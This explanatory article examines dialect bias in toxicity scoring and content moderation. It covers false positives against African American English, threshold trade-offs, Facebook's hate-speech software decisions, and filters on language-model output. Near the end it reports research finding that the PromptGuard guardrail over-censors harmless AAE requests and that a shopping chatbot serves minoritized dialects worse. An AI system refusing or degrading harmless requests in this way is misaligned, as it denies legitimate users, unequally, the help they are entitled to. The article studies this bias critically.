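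A platform could separate the causes by recording what triggered each review, what the reviewer decided and whether an appeal succeeded. AAE speakers could then judge random samples of removed posts and posts left up, without seeing these records. Without the posts left up, the study could not measure the false positive rate or missed abuse.

Even those records would miss some harm, because when users reword or abandon a post, there is no wrong removal to count. Lace Watkins, who ran a 10,000-member Facebook page on anti-racism, said that she and other Black users wrote "wipipo" instead of "white people" to avoid deletion.

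### Abuse that stays up

In the example with 100,000 posts per group, suppose the platform raises the threshold, which halves both false positive rates but lowers recall from 80% to 60%. Wrong flags fall from 1,980 to 990 in Group A and from 3,960 to 1,980 in Group B. But another 200 abusive posts from each group stay up, and Group B still gets twice as many wrong flags as Group A.

Whether this is a good trade-off depends on whom those 400 posts attack, and error rates by author do not show that. Sabadin and colleagues warn that making a system less sensitive to one dialect also reduces protection for that dialect's speakers. This warning applies to abuse written in the dialect, including harassment within a community. It applies less to racist abuse in SAE, because a change limited to AAE posts would not make that abuse less likely to be caught. Raising the threshold for everyone weakens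 protection against both.

A Washington Post investigation from November 2021, republished by the Press Herald, found that Facebook had decided not to let its software delete many slurs automatically, because the software couldn't easily recognise positive or colloquial uses within a community. The decision would have protected reclaimed slurs, but it also applied to outsiders who used the same words as insults. Their posts would stay up unless a user reported them or Facebook found them another way.

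According to the same investigation, the software consistently failed to remove the most derogatory racist posts. An internal document from April 2020 said that about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal expressed contempt, inferiority or disgust towards white people and men. Yet 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful in 2019 targeted Black people, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ people. The two percentages measure different things, so their difference is not the amount of abuse missed. Mild insults such as "men are pigs" were also more common than the worst abuse, so they would make up a large share of removals even if the system were accurate.

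Facebook's researchers proposed limiting automatic removal to hate speech against five groups, including Black people, while still deleting direct threats against anyone. Executives rejected most of the plan in February 2020. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said it would have reduced automated removals of other hate speech, such as claims that women are inferior. That is a real drawback. The executives did agree to end automatic deletion of attacks on white people, men and Americans, but this change did not by itself help the software find more anti-Black abuse.

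Sabadin and colleagues argue that wrongful flags and missed abuse have a common cause, because a system that relies on surface wording will misclassify both friendly slurs and polite hostility. They acknowledge that the evidence for each error mostly comes from different populations. The accounts from Facebook suggest that both errors could affect Black users of a single platform, although those errors came partly from Facebook's policies as well as from how its software classified the text.

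### When scores filter a model's output

Developers also use toxicity scores to control what language models write. They can discard a draft that scores too high, or use the scores to steer the model towards safer words. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, published in 2021, examines how these methods affect AAE.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text harder to predict. For a text of N words, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i after the words before it:

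perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × sum of ln(pᵢ)]

A model that gives every word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. If detoxification lowers each probability to 1 in 40, perplexity rises to 40. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports that perplexity rose disproportionately on text that mentioned minority identities and on text in AAE, compared with White-aligned English. The models also wrote less well when prompted in AAE. The researchers attribute this to correlations in the data that lead detoxification methods to treat the dialect itself as toxic and steer models away from it.

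A filter that keeps the lowest-scoring text can disadvantage a dialect even when no score comes near a removal threshold. Suppose a chatbot drafts two replies, "I can't forget you" and "Cant fuhgit you", and software keeps the one with the lower score. Perspective gave both low scores, so a forum with a threshold of 0.7 would leave both up, but the chatbot would always send the one in standard spelling because it scored lower. Nobody would receive a removal notice or have a decision to appeal.

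Newer work finds unequal service but doesn't trace it to an output filter. Harvey and colleagues audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, and found that it gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minoritized dialects of English, and that typos made the problem worse. They could only send prompts and read the replies, so the cause could be a filter, poorer understanding of the dialect or both. Kim and colleagues come closer with their finding that the guardrail PromptGuard over-censored harmless requests more often in AAE, but PromptGuard acts on the request, and the output is an image. A developer could isolate an output filter's effect on text by running the same chatbot on matched prompts with the filter on and then off.
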